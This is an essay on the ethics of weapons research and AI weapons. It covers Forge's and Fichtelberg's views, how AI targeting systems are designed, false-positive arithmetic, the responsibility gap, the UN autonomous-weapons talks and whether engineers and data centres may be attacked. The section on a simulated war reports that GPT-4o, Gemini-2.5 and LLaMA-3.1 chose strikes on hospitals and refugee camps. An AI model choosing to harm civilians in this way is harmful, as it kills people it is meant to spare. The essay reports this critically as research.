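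One of the two bombs used an implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a nuclear explosion. Forge points out that today's thermonuclear weapons use the same method. Those weapons may have prevented a third world war but may still cause one, so nobody can yet say whether the design has done more good than harm. A rifle designer can at least consider the effects of earlier rifles over many wars, but a single nuclear war could outweigh everything that came before it. If an unjustified use does a thousand times as much harm as a justified use prevents, the share of uses that must be justified to break even is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9%. For such a weapon, Forge's demand for near-certainty follows from the arithmetic, without any claim about failing to prevent harm.

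The case also counts against his old exception for emergencies. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an American defence study, notes that people who worked on the bomb thought the United States could never have built it in peacetime because Congress would not have approved the spending. A rule that permits weapons research only under immediate threat would probably have allowed research on the most destructive weapon of all.

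### Certainty and blame

Galliott's other main complaint is that Forge asks too much of engineers and "admits no shades of grey". Large teams design modern weapons, and Galliott thinks their members should bear different degrees of responsibility. He also considers a world in which everyone refuses such work close to a utopia.

Forge replies that responsibility does not come in degrees but blame does. All the designers of a weapon are responsible for providing a means to kill, but how much blame each deserves depends on the circumstances. They are not responsible for every killing committed with it. Death squads in the German-occupied Soviet Union shot at least a million innocent people with a carbine that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898, but Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for those murders. Forge says designers are responsible for particular killings if they had reason to believe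 that soldiers would use the weapon in that conflict.

Forge does not apply this rule consistently. Later in the same debate, he says Kalashnikov is among those responsible for the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953, although Kalashnikov could not have known about it when he began his work in 1941. Mauser could not have known about the death squads either. Perhaps Forge means only that Kalashnikov is responsible for providing the rifle, but then Mauser is responsible in the same way.

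Allowing degrees of blame gives Galliott much of what he wants. A junior draughtsman can deserve far less blame than the chief designer, for the reasons Lepora and Goodin give in their account of complicity. But Forge thinks both should refuse the work, however much blame each would deserve.

Forge still requires certainty of designers. He says that those who wanted only good uses have no excuse, because it is impossible to design a weapon that people can use only for good. That is true, but it also applies to the weapons that factories produce. The managers who built T-34s in 1944 had no guarantee that every tank would be used well, and some of the surviving tanks were available for the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe. Forge still thinks those managers were justified. If they needed only good reason to expect more benefit than harm, it is unclear why a designer should need a guarantee.

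In a review of Forge's 2019 book *The Morality of Weapons Research* in *Metascience*, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wrote that Forge had shown weapons research to be "a formidable challenge for practical ethics", but that how to deal with it "remains to be seen". This verdict is fair. Forge gives designers good reason to justify their work before they start, and to consider the people who will copy it as well as the customer who pays for it, but he does not show that every such justification must fail.

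## Weapons that should not be built, and design choices in AI weapons

Forge does not show that all weapons research is wrong, but there may be weapons that engineers should refuse to build for anyone. The in bello conditions can help identify them, but they need some rewording because they are rules about attacks and a designer has only a weapon to judge. For discrimination, the designer has to consider whether soldiers can aim the weapon at combatants and military objects, and whether its effects will stay confined to those targets. For proportionality, the designer has to weigh the harm it usually does to bystanders against the military advantage it brings. For necessity, the designer has to consider whether it hurts people more than it must to stop them fighting.

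Governments have judged weapon designs by military necessity since at least 1868, when Russia called a conference that banned exploding bullets. The Russian army had developed a bullet that exploded on hitting even a soft target. An ordinary bullet would already have put the soldier out of action, so the explosion only made the wound worse.

### Inherently immoral weapons

According to Fichtelberg, engineers must not work on weapons that are inherently cruel, indiscriminate or unchivalrous. A laser built to blind people is cruel, and a treaty banned such lasers in 1995 while armies were still developing them. A germ that spreads from person to person is indiscriminate. Chivalry, which modern lists of the in bello conditions usually omit, forbids treachery such as pretending to surrender, and it would rule out a bomb made to look like a toy.

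Fichtelberg explains "inherently" in two ways. He says that the prescribed use of such a weapon breaks the rules of war, and that the weapon has no ethical use at all. The second claim is much stronger. He applies it to chemical weapons, citing the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but an army could drop mustard gas on a camp in an empty desert and hurt only enemy soldiers. Because gas is not always indiscriminate, the case against every use of it has to rest on cruelty, which is also open to dispute. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1925 that mustard gas was kinder than high explosive because it killed a far smaller share of the people it injured. Galliott makes a similar complaint about the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a weapon of war, so soldiers may end up shooting people they could have driven off.

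There are better reasons for the ban than the nature of gas. Troops under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from something deadly, and may retaliate with their deadliest weapons. American soldiers in Vietnam also used tear gas to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers so that they could shoot them. And inspectors can check compliance with a ban on all gas much more easily than with a ban on only its cruel uses. An engineer should therefore refuse to make chemical weapons even if a few uses of them would be permissible.

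Biological weapons fit Fichtelberg's description better. In 1942 British scientists tested anthrax on sheep on the Scottish island of Gruinard, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but plague can, so an army that released plague would have even less control over whom it killed.

Fichtelberg exempts research into defences against these weapons, and the building of mock weapons to learn how an enemy's would work. He thinks such researchers deserve blame only if they are aware that their superiors may misuse the results. The risk of misuse can be hard to judge. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. It contained no live germs, but some American officials still doubted that the work was legal. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme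 in institutes that officially developed vaccines and medicines. The quantity of germs produced is probably the best clue for a researcher in such a place, because filling warheads takes tons of a germ, far more than the tiny amount needed to test a vaccine.

Fichtelberg places "morally mixed" weapons, which have a few legitimate uses and many bad ones, between inherently immoral weapons and purely defensive ones. His first examples are napalm and flamethrowers, which had a legitimate use against fortified gun positions in the Second World War. Similarly, a 1980 treaty protocol forbids aircraft to drop incendiary bombs on military targets among civilians, but not on troops in open country.

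Landmines are also a mixed case, because they are no crueller than shells but go on killing for decades. Fichtelberg cites a campaign group's figures that 30–40% of victims are under fifteen. He allows that mines may be acceptable in a place like the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, which civilians cannot enter. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian invasion. Engineers in these countries could make mines less harmful by designing them to disarm themselves after a few weeks, as long as the mechanism is reliable.

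Fichtelberg says engineers share responsibility for a mixed weapon if the circumstances in which it breaks the rules are common enough, but he does not say how common they must be. The break-even share used above to test Forge's argument is one way to work out that threshold.

### Weapons meant never to be used

Fichtelberg also counts nuclear weapons, in their current form, as inherently immoral. He relies on the International Court of Justice, which said in 1996 that their destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time". But the court held only that using them would generally break the law of war, and it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. Some nuclear weapons also endanger civilians less than others. During the Cold War the American navy had nuclear depth charges for sinking submarines, and one exploding in the middle of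 the Atlantic would have killed sailors but probably few civilians.

Suppose Fichtelberg is right that a warhead has no permissible use. He infers that nobody may design it, because engineers "fashion weapons to be used". Nuclear deterrence seems to be a counterexample. A government that orders the missiles hopes never to fire them, and if the threat prevents a war, the missiles have saved lives without killing anyone.

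Fichtelberg could reply that the threat works only if the enemy believes it, so engineers must design a weapon that would destroy a city, and crews must train to launch it. If destroying a city is wrong, planning to do so seems wrong too. Walzer took this problem seriously but still defended deterrence, though only as a necessity for states with no other way to be safe.

Even so, deterrence and safety work are both counterexamples to the claim that a weapon with no permissible use may never be built. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Engineers who designed better switches were developing a weapon that Fichtelberg thinks nobody could rightly use, but their work protected people by making an accidental explosion less likely.

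Building a weapon is not automatically permissible because it is meant as a deterrent. The engineer still has to weigh the wars it may prevent against the chance that deterrence fails, and consider whether a less terrible weapon would deter the enemy equally well. States once kept nerve gas partly to deter other states from using it. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, so they evidently thought they could do without this deterrent.

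### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its own weapons since the 1970s.

Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. If not, they consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. These tests cover most of what Fichtelberg means by cruel and indiscriminate weapons.

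Reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. This standard is close to Fichtelberg's view that the designer of an ordinary weapon is not responsible when soldiers use it against civilians, and far from Forge's view. Reviewers apply no ad bellum conditions, so a weapon can pass even if its first customer is planning an invasion. They also don't try to predict who will copy the design. The duty to review weapons falls on states, so a company may work on a weapon for years before any government lawyer sees it. Many states have no regular review procedure, and those that do rarely publish the results. An engineer who hears that the lawyers have approved a weapon learns little more than that it is not illegal in itself. Schwarz argues in Ethics & International Affairs that it is wrong to start by asking how to make instruments of violence legally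 compliant.

Software is also harder to review than a rifle because it can change after the review. An update can change which objects a targeting system recognizes, and a system that learns may change without an update. Galliott suggests that governments strengthen their Article 36 rules if manufacturers fail to regulate themselves.

### How designers of AI weapons help to choose targets

The designers of an AI targeting system, unlike the designer of a rifle, have some say over who is attacked. They decide what the system classifies as a target, what confidence level it requires, what the operator sees and whether anyone can stop an attack.

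The categories an AI weapon uses to classify targets matter most. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but a person's status depends on what they are doing, and a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a permissible target. Training examples can also introduce mistakes. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the American government in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless evidence after their deaths showed they were innocent. If programmers labelled their data that way, the system would record the killing of a farmer as a success, and its measured error rate would be misleadingly low.

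*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, is about what operators should see. In one of its three imaginary scenarios, a submarine's software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. It alerts the operator to the uncertainty and marks the parts of the image that influenced the result, and the operator can see that a harpoon on a fishing boat caused the problem. In another, the software detects people near a military camp but cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer turns a camera on them and finds that they are children. The officer can always overrule the system or wait for more information, and has to click on each warning to record having seen it.

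These are sensible features, but the scenarios were written to go well. The officer watching the camp has only two events to review and enough time to look at both. With two hundred events, most officers would start clicking without looking, and the record would then do more to protect the manufacturer than to protect children.

In the third scenario, an enemy armoured vehicle stops beside a school. The operator asks the assistant whether the vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant answers no, because of the school. In law the vehicle is still a military object, and whether soldiers may attack it depends on proportionality, which includes whether children are in the school, how big the explosion would be and how much the vehicle matters. The programmers have replaced that judgment with a simple rule. The rule is cautious and probably good, but they could as easily have written a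 less cautious one, and the operator might not have noticed.

An operator needs a radio link to abort a strike, and an enemy can jam it. Some drones in Ukraine therefore keep steering towards their target on their own after they lose contact. The designer has to decide whether the drone should do this, because jamming makes a drone that aborts useless, but nobody can call off one that continues if a bus comes round the corner. Continuing for the last five seconds adds little risk, because a human approved the target just before, but the same rule would be reckless in a weapon that circles over a town for hours.

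### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong targets

The most technical of these choices is the threshold at which the software classifies someone as a target. Suppose a system scans 10,000 people in a town, of whom 100 are combatants. It correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 civilians. That is 90 combatants and 198 civilians, so more than two thirds of the people it flags are civilians.

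In general, if *b* is the share of people scanned who are combatants, *s* the share of combatants the system recognizes and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged people who really are combatants is

*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The designer can raise the threshold so that the software flags a person only at a higher confidence score. Suppose this reduces the false-positive rate to 0.1% but also means the system recognizes only half of the combatants. Or suppose the army keeps the original threshold and uses the system at the front, where 8,000 of the 10,000 people are combatants.

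| Where and how the army uses it | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, original threshold | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| Town, higher threshold | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Front line, original threshold | 7,200 | 40 | 0.6% |

A good test result at the front does not show that an army can use the same software in a town. A maker who knows this and sells the system without saying so is at least negligent.

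Even after a human check, most of the targets may be civilians. If an operator in the town rejects half of the 198 civilians and none of the 90 combatants, 99 of the remaining 189 people are civilians. A second source can do better. The theologian Charles Camosy, in the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), supports a bill in the US Congress that would, for five years, require armed forces to verify AI targets against a source that is not AI. Suppose that source confirms 80% of the 90 combatants and wrongly confirms 5% of the 198 civilians. About 72 combatants and 10 civilians remain, so civilians are 12% of the targets. This works only if the two sources make different mistakes. If both rely on the same phone records, the second will mostly repeat the errors of the first.

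In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, that about a tenth of them were marked by mistake, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each person. The Israeli army answered that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets. If the report is right, thousands of people were wrongly marked. A false-positive rate of a tenth would have been much worse, because the system would have wrongly marked a tenth of all the non-militants it assessed.

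### Language models in a simulated war

Some armed forces now want AI to suggest plans as well as recognize objects. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three large language models chose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model played all six imaginary countries in a fourteen-turn air conflict. Each turn, every country could take three actions from a list of thirty, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, and five were strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Each model ran the simulation thirty times, ten times each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

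All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each civilian or dual-use strike would kill. The models chose strikes with higher expected death tolls as the conflict went on, with the average rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference.

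Six countries taking three actions a turn for fourteen turns make up to 252 actions per simulation, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That is still bad, because the options were labelled and LLaMA could not have mistaken a civilian target for a military one. The setup may have encouraged violence, though, as half of the thirty options were strikes. Drinkall did not test human officers, so we cannot say whether they would have done better.

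The results are a poor guide to today's models, because OpenAI and Google have since released several generations of more capable ones and armed forces may use versions trained for military work. Better reasoning will not necessarily fix the fault, because the models could already recognize a hospital. The experiment is more useful as a test that a company selling a planning model can run before every release, with fewer strikes on the list and with the comparison to human decisions that Drinkall leaves to future research.

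### The responsibility gap

The philosophers Andreas Matthias, in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, in 2007, argued that if a weapon that selects its own targets kills a family, sometimes nobody would be to blame. A machine that learns can act in ways its programmers did not choose and could not predict. The commander who sends it out does not control which target it picks. The machine cannot be guilty, since punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so an army may not use a weapon if nobody would be responsible for the deaths it causes. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do but act too independently for their commanders to be fully responsible either.

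Galliott and Forge agree that designers do not escape responsibility this way. In 2021, Galliott wrote that Sparrow underestimates how much people still do in even the most autonomous systems. That reply is less convincing now. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, is about AI that already directs weapons with minimal human oversight. Galliott also argues that a designer who knows that a weapon could malfunction cannot claim to be surprised when it does.

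His point about malfunctions still holds. An officer who fires unguided rockets into a town cannot predict where each will land, but is responsible for the people they kill because firing them there was reckless. The same is true of an officer who releases an unpredictable drone over a town, and of a company that says it is safe to do so. If everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something nobody could have expected, the deaths were an accident, as when a well-made shell goes astray.

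A more practical difficulty is that everyone involved may have relied on someone else. The programmer met the error rate set in the contract, the lawyer trusted the test results, and the commander trusted the lawyer. Each may deserve some blame, but so little that no court would convict any of them. Companies can reduce this problem by recording who set each threshold, where they tested the system, and who approved its use elsewhere. Galliott suggests using the software itself to keep these records.

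Forge says he has nothing to add about who is responsible for a particular death, so his view would not settle that question for the family whose relatives were killed. He holds that the designers had already done wrong before anyone deployed the weapon, by bringing a new means of harm into the world. They would therefore be guilty even if the drone never hit the wrong person.

### Precision and human judgment

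Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons will spare civilians because they make fewer mistakes than people do. Camosy quotes a co-founder of the arms company Anduril, who asked in 2024 what moral high ground there was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. There is none, but landmines are among the least discriminating weapons in use, and the comparison does not show that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who can usually recognize a school bus.

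Galliott's examples are more persuasive. He wants weapons that abort an ordered strike if they detect the Red Cross symbol, or that store the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, had given American forces its coordinates, but the crew had taken off without the list of protected sites. Software that blocked strikes on listed hospitals might have saved those people. Galliott also thinks engineers can have a duty to build such weapons.

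However, Moffett (2026) argues in *The Human Cost of AI in War* that precision is not enough to limit civilian casualties. One reason is that a precise weapon hits whatever someone aims it at. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul hit the intended car but killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, because the operators had mistaken him for a bomber. Another reason is that armies may strike more often when each strike seems less harmful to civilians. If a new weapon cuts civilian deaths per strike from two to one, but the air force makes 300 strikes instead of 100, total civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300.

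Camosy objects even to autonomous weapons that make fewer mistakes. The Pentagon funds a programme called ASIMOV that is developing ways to measure the ethical difficulty of situations in which armed forces might use autonomous systems. Camosy says it will score such things as whether a target is a civilian and whether the expected deaths are worth it. He answers that in just war theory these judgments "absolutely require a human being". Relevant Radio's *The Future of Combat is Here. But is it Moral?* (2026) reports that the Catholic bishop James Conley wrote that autonomous weapons could not be used justly "even in a just war".

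Camosy's reason is human dignity. He told the station that such weapons reduce people to a data set. The ICRC's *autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes a similar view from Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who hold that letting a machine decide to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity. The military analyst Paul Scharre finds this argument bizarre, because soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that he misses the point, since nobody claims that being killed by a robot is more horrible than being killed in another way. But *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that it is hard to find an affront to dignity that is common to all autonomous weapons and unique to them. An artillery crew firing at a map reference,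 for example, knows even less about the people it kills than a drone's software does. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but advises against relying on dignity alone, because other weapons violate it too.

Proportionality gives Camosy a better argument. No measurement can establish how many bystanders' lives a bridge is worth, so somebody has to make that judgment and answer for it. If a weapon relies on a score, a programmer has already made the judgment, perhaps years earlier, without knowing the circumstances of the attack. Leveringhaus (2022) treats the replacement of human agency as a separate objection from dignity and the responsibility gap. This seems right, because the problem remains even if we know which programmer to blame.

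Put this way, the objection is stronger against some designs than others. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The captain who switches one on has already judged that anything flying at the ship as fast as a missile is a threat, and little is likely to change in the next minute. The objection is stronger against a drone that hunts for people in a city all day, because the commander cannot know who will be there by evening. Designers can limit a weapon to attacking vehicles, to an area of one square kilometre or to ten minutes of operation, and each limit makes the commander's judgment more likely to still be correct when the weapon fires. The objection does not apply to software that can only cancel an attack, like the kind that might have helped in Kunduz.

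Camosy admits that refusing autonomous weapons may give an advantage to Russia, China or terrorist groups. He compares this with refusing to bomb Dresden or Hiroshima, even though both bombings served a military goal. The comparison holds only if letting a machine choose targets is wrong in itself, as burning a city full of civilians is. If careful trials showed that a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same streets, Camosy would have to accept the deaths of the civilians it would have spared so that a human could make the decision. The principle of necessity, which requires the least harmful means, would favour the machine. Nobody has shown anything like this for fighting in cities, so for now designers have good reason to keep a human in charge of such attacks.

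### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement whose protocols cover blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. All 128 member states must agree to any decision. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members will decide only afterwards whether the text will be binding.

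The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about a hundred states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American government preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It does in the sense that discrimination and proportionality apply to attacks with any weapon. But those rules do not specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own, or whether it may search for people at all, and a designer needs to know both.

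The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. In August it had published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026). Three days after the conference, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026).

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. A definition that is too broad would include the guns that protect ships, while a narrow one would exempt any system whose operator has to press a button, even if the operator has only twenty seconds to decide.

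Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state can block an agreement. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, and the resulting treaty ended nearly all of the legal trade in anti-personnel mines, even though the United States and Russia never joined. The ban worked partly because a mine is easy to recognize, but an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it attacks on its own, because a software update can remove the need for an operator's approval.

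## Whether weapons makers may be attacked

If engineers contribute enough to a war for its rules to bind them, an enemy might argue that they contribute enough to be targets. Fichtelberg comes close to this conclusion. He calls engineers and others in similar jobs "quasi-combatants" and compares them with armed civilians, whom he considers legitimate targets. He denies that engineers are liable "in the same fashion as a combatant", but he is writing about blame there, and he never says whether the enemy may attack them.

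### Duties without liability

Shooting at people both gives the armed civilian duties and makes him a target. But a person can have duties without being a target. An army medic has a duty to treat wounded enemies, but nobody may attack the medic. On McMahan's view, soldiers resisting an invasion must spare civilians, even though the soldiers have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. So engineers can have duties under just war theory and still be protected from attack.

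Breaking one of those duties does not remove the protection either, because people are liable to attack only if harming them would help to stop a threat, not as punishment. A retired chemist who developed a nerve gas twenty years ago did wrong, but killing him now would not help to stop any threat.

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros points out that it can be permissible to kill people who are not liable. Proportionality permits killing some bystanders as a side effect. Suppose a raid on a shell factory would kill 200 workers, and destroying the factory is important enough to justify killing up to 100 bystanders. The air force may go ahead if the workers are liable, because their deaths then do not count against the raid. Otherwise, it has to find another way, such as bombing at night when the factory is empty.

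### Guns and food

*The Traditional Theory of the Just War* quotes Walzer's view that soldiers lose their immunity from attack "because they pose a danger to other people", whether or not they are guilty of anything. Among civilian workers, he separates those who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers need to live. In his view, an air force may attack tank factory workers only at work, and only if it is militarily necessary. It may not attack cannery workers, even if the cannery produces only army rations.

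Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, challenges this distinction by arguing that starving soldiers cannot fire their guns, so the cannery contributes to the killing too. Walzer's defenders can reply that soldiers need food even in peacetime, whereas only the shells make them dangerous. This reply works for bread, but less well for a ration pack designed to keep a patrol in the field for a week. Some workplaces also mix the two kinds of supply, so one warehouse packer may handle both drone parts and socks within an hour. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*.

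If Fabre is right that the line fails, either cannery workers lose their immunity or some munitions workers regain it. Army surgeons could also lose their immunity, because they send soldiers back to the front. Fabre and McMahan avoid some of these results by making liability depend on how much a person contributes to an unjust threat, as Carolina Sartorio explains in a post in Justice Everywhere's *Yearly Archive* (2020). Most workers in either kind of factory contribute little, so on this view few of them would be liable to be killed.

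But munitions workers may contribute more than this suggests. Suppose 2,000 people make 10,000 shells a day for 250 days a year, which is 1,250 shells per worker each year. If an army fires 500 shells for every enemy soldier it kills, each worker's shells kill two or three people a year, while many soldiers never kill anyone. Sartorio objects to the whole approach because she thinks causation does not come in degrees. If she is right, workers cannot keep their immunity on the ground that they caused the deaths only slightly. Christie goes further in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, arguing that people can be liable without being causally responsible at all.

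McMahan also requires that the person be morally responsible for the threat and that the threat be unjust. So an invader may not attack the defenders' munitions workers, or even their soldiers. On the invader's side, a worker who took the job freely and could have known what the war was about may be liable to attack, if killing that worker is necessary and proportionate. During the Second World War, Germany made many of its weapons with forced labour. Those labourers seem to be legitimate targets while at work under Walzer's test, which does not depend on guilt, but not under McMahan's. That counts in McMahan's favour, although a bomber crew cannot tell which workers are volunteers.

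Some philosophers think every civilian is immune from attack because soldiers freely decide whether to use what civilians provide. Kelly, in *The Dissipation of Liability*, tries to defend this theory of intervening agency. The general's free choice did not clear the fuse engineer of complicity in the attack on the market, but it may still matter to whether the engineer can permissibly be attacked, because someone can deserve part of the blame for a killing without having done enough to lose the right to live.

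### The designer at home

On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers attacked the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, and the first wave aimed at the housing estate where the scientists slept. The raid killed Walter Thiel, who had led the design of the V-2 rocket's engine. Many of the bombs fell on a nearby labour camp and killed hundreds of foreign workers.

Walzer's rule forbids aiming at a munitions worker's house, and there is no obvious reason to treat a designer's house differently. McMahan and Fabre could more easily defend killing Thiel. He was contributing a great deal to an unjust war, he was hard to replace, and V-2s later killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp. But neither the foreign workers nor the scientists' children were liable to attack on any of these views, and their deaths must count in full against the raid.

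The question came up again in June 2025, when Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists, several of them at home. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued that such scientists may be lawful targets because their work is so important to military operations. In *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon reports that most lawyers disagree and hold that scientists remain protected unless they are part of a specific military operation.

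The majority's rule is better. If importance were enough to justify an attack, each side could kill the other's best engineers at home, and each would decide for itself who was important. Killing designers is also less likely to be necessary than killing soldiers, because a weapon years from completion leaves time to sabotage the project or negotiate an end to it. Even McMahan would keep the legal ban on attacking civilians.

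### What the law permits

According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, technology companies and their employees are protected as civilians by default, but employees can lose that protection through their actions, and company property can lose it through how an armed force uses it. SIPRI links the renewed interest in this rule to reports that armed forces used AI from private suppliers in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela.

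Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines this, so lawyers usually begin with the ICRC's guidance, which Melzer (2009) wrote. As Völkerrechtsblog sets it out, the guidance has three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

1. It is likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
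2. It causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. The person designed it to help one side and hurt the other.

The second test protects most weapons makers, because the guidance expressly says that designing and producing weapons, even when indispensable, only builds up a side's capacity to do harm. Munitions workers therefore remain civilians. The enemy may still bomb their factory, but anyone planning the raid has to count the workers' deaths in judging proportionality. The law protects these workers more than Walzer does, since he classes them with soldiers during their shift.

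A cloud engineer who keeps a targeting system running is harder to classify. The American company Palantir makes Maven, an AI system that American forces use to find targets, and sends some of its engineers to work alongside its military customers and set up the software for their operations. Keskin Kalyon argues in Völkerrechtsblog that an engineer operating Maven in the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities, even without knowing which strikes will follow. Melzer makes the same point about someone who trains fighters for a planned attack without knowing its date. Palantir's personnel staff and the engineers who work on its general software would keep their protection from attack.

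This seems right for an engineer who adjusts the software so that tonight's target list comes out on time, but it is less clear for one who restarts a crashed server that fifty customers share. The guidance protects someone who drives bombs to a storehouse but not someone who loads them onto an aircraft for a particular raid, and restarting the server could be comparable to either, depending on what was running on it. The third test may help an engineer who didn't know what was running, but not much in practice, because the enemy cannot see what the engineer knows.

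The moral theories are harsher on the engineer who does know. Walzer would presumably treat targeting software as something soldiers need in order to fight. He protects munitions workers at home, but that rule assumes they leave their work at the factory, and an engineer on call may work from home. Under McMahan's theory, the engineer is not liable if the campaign's cause is just, but one who knowingly keeps an unjust campaign going week after week may be more responsible than a conscript guarding an airfield.

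Daniels (2015), in *Just War and Administrative Personnel in the Private Military Industry*, argues that just war theory lets enemy combatants harm even the office staff of private military firms while they are at work. If the same reasoning applied to software companies, enemy combatants could justifiably attack Palantir's payroll clerks at work. That seems a good reason not to extend it to those companies, since a clerk who pays programmers is about as far from the fighting as one who pays farmers.

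### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed-136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, by landing near it. Kahn (2026) reports failures in banking and payment services, and people in the Emirates also lost food-delivery apps. A second group of Amazon facilities in Bahrain failed in April, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover the data stored only in that region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many by using backups.

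Iran gave several reasons for attacking Amazon's data centres. State television said the first strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran also argued that American forces used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to the legal site Lawfare. In April the Revolutionary Guard described a strike in Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July it said cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site in response to the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction, but BTW Media found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States.

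Under the law, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt apply this test in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security. Amazon's contract to provide cloud services to the Pentagon does not settle whether a data centre is a military objective, which depends on how armed forces use that particular building or are going to use it. A centre that once trained a military AI model but does nothing more for the armed forces is not a military objective.

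Amazon also hosts Maven, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, but nobody has shown publicly that Maven or any other military system was running in the centres Iran hit. The Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. But AI for urgent operations works faster on nearby computers, so military use of the Gulf sites is possible. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a building as civilian. Iran therefore needed to establish what the centres were used for before it attacked them, and its own explanation suggests that it had not. Retaliation for an assassination does not meet the test either, because revenge is not a military advantage.

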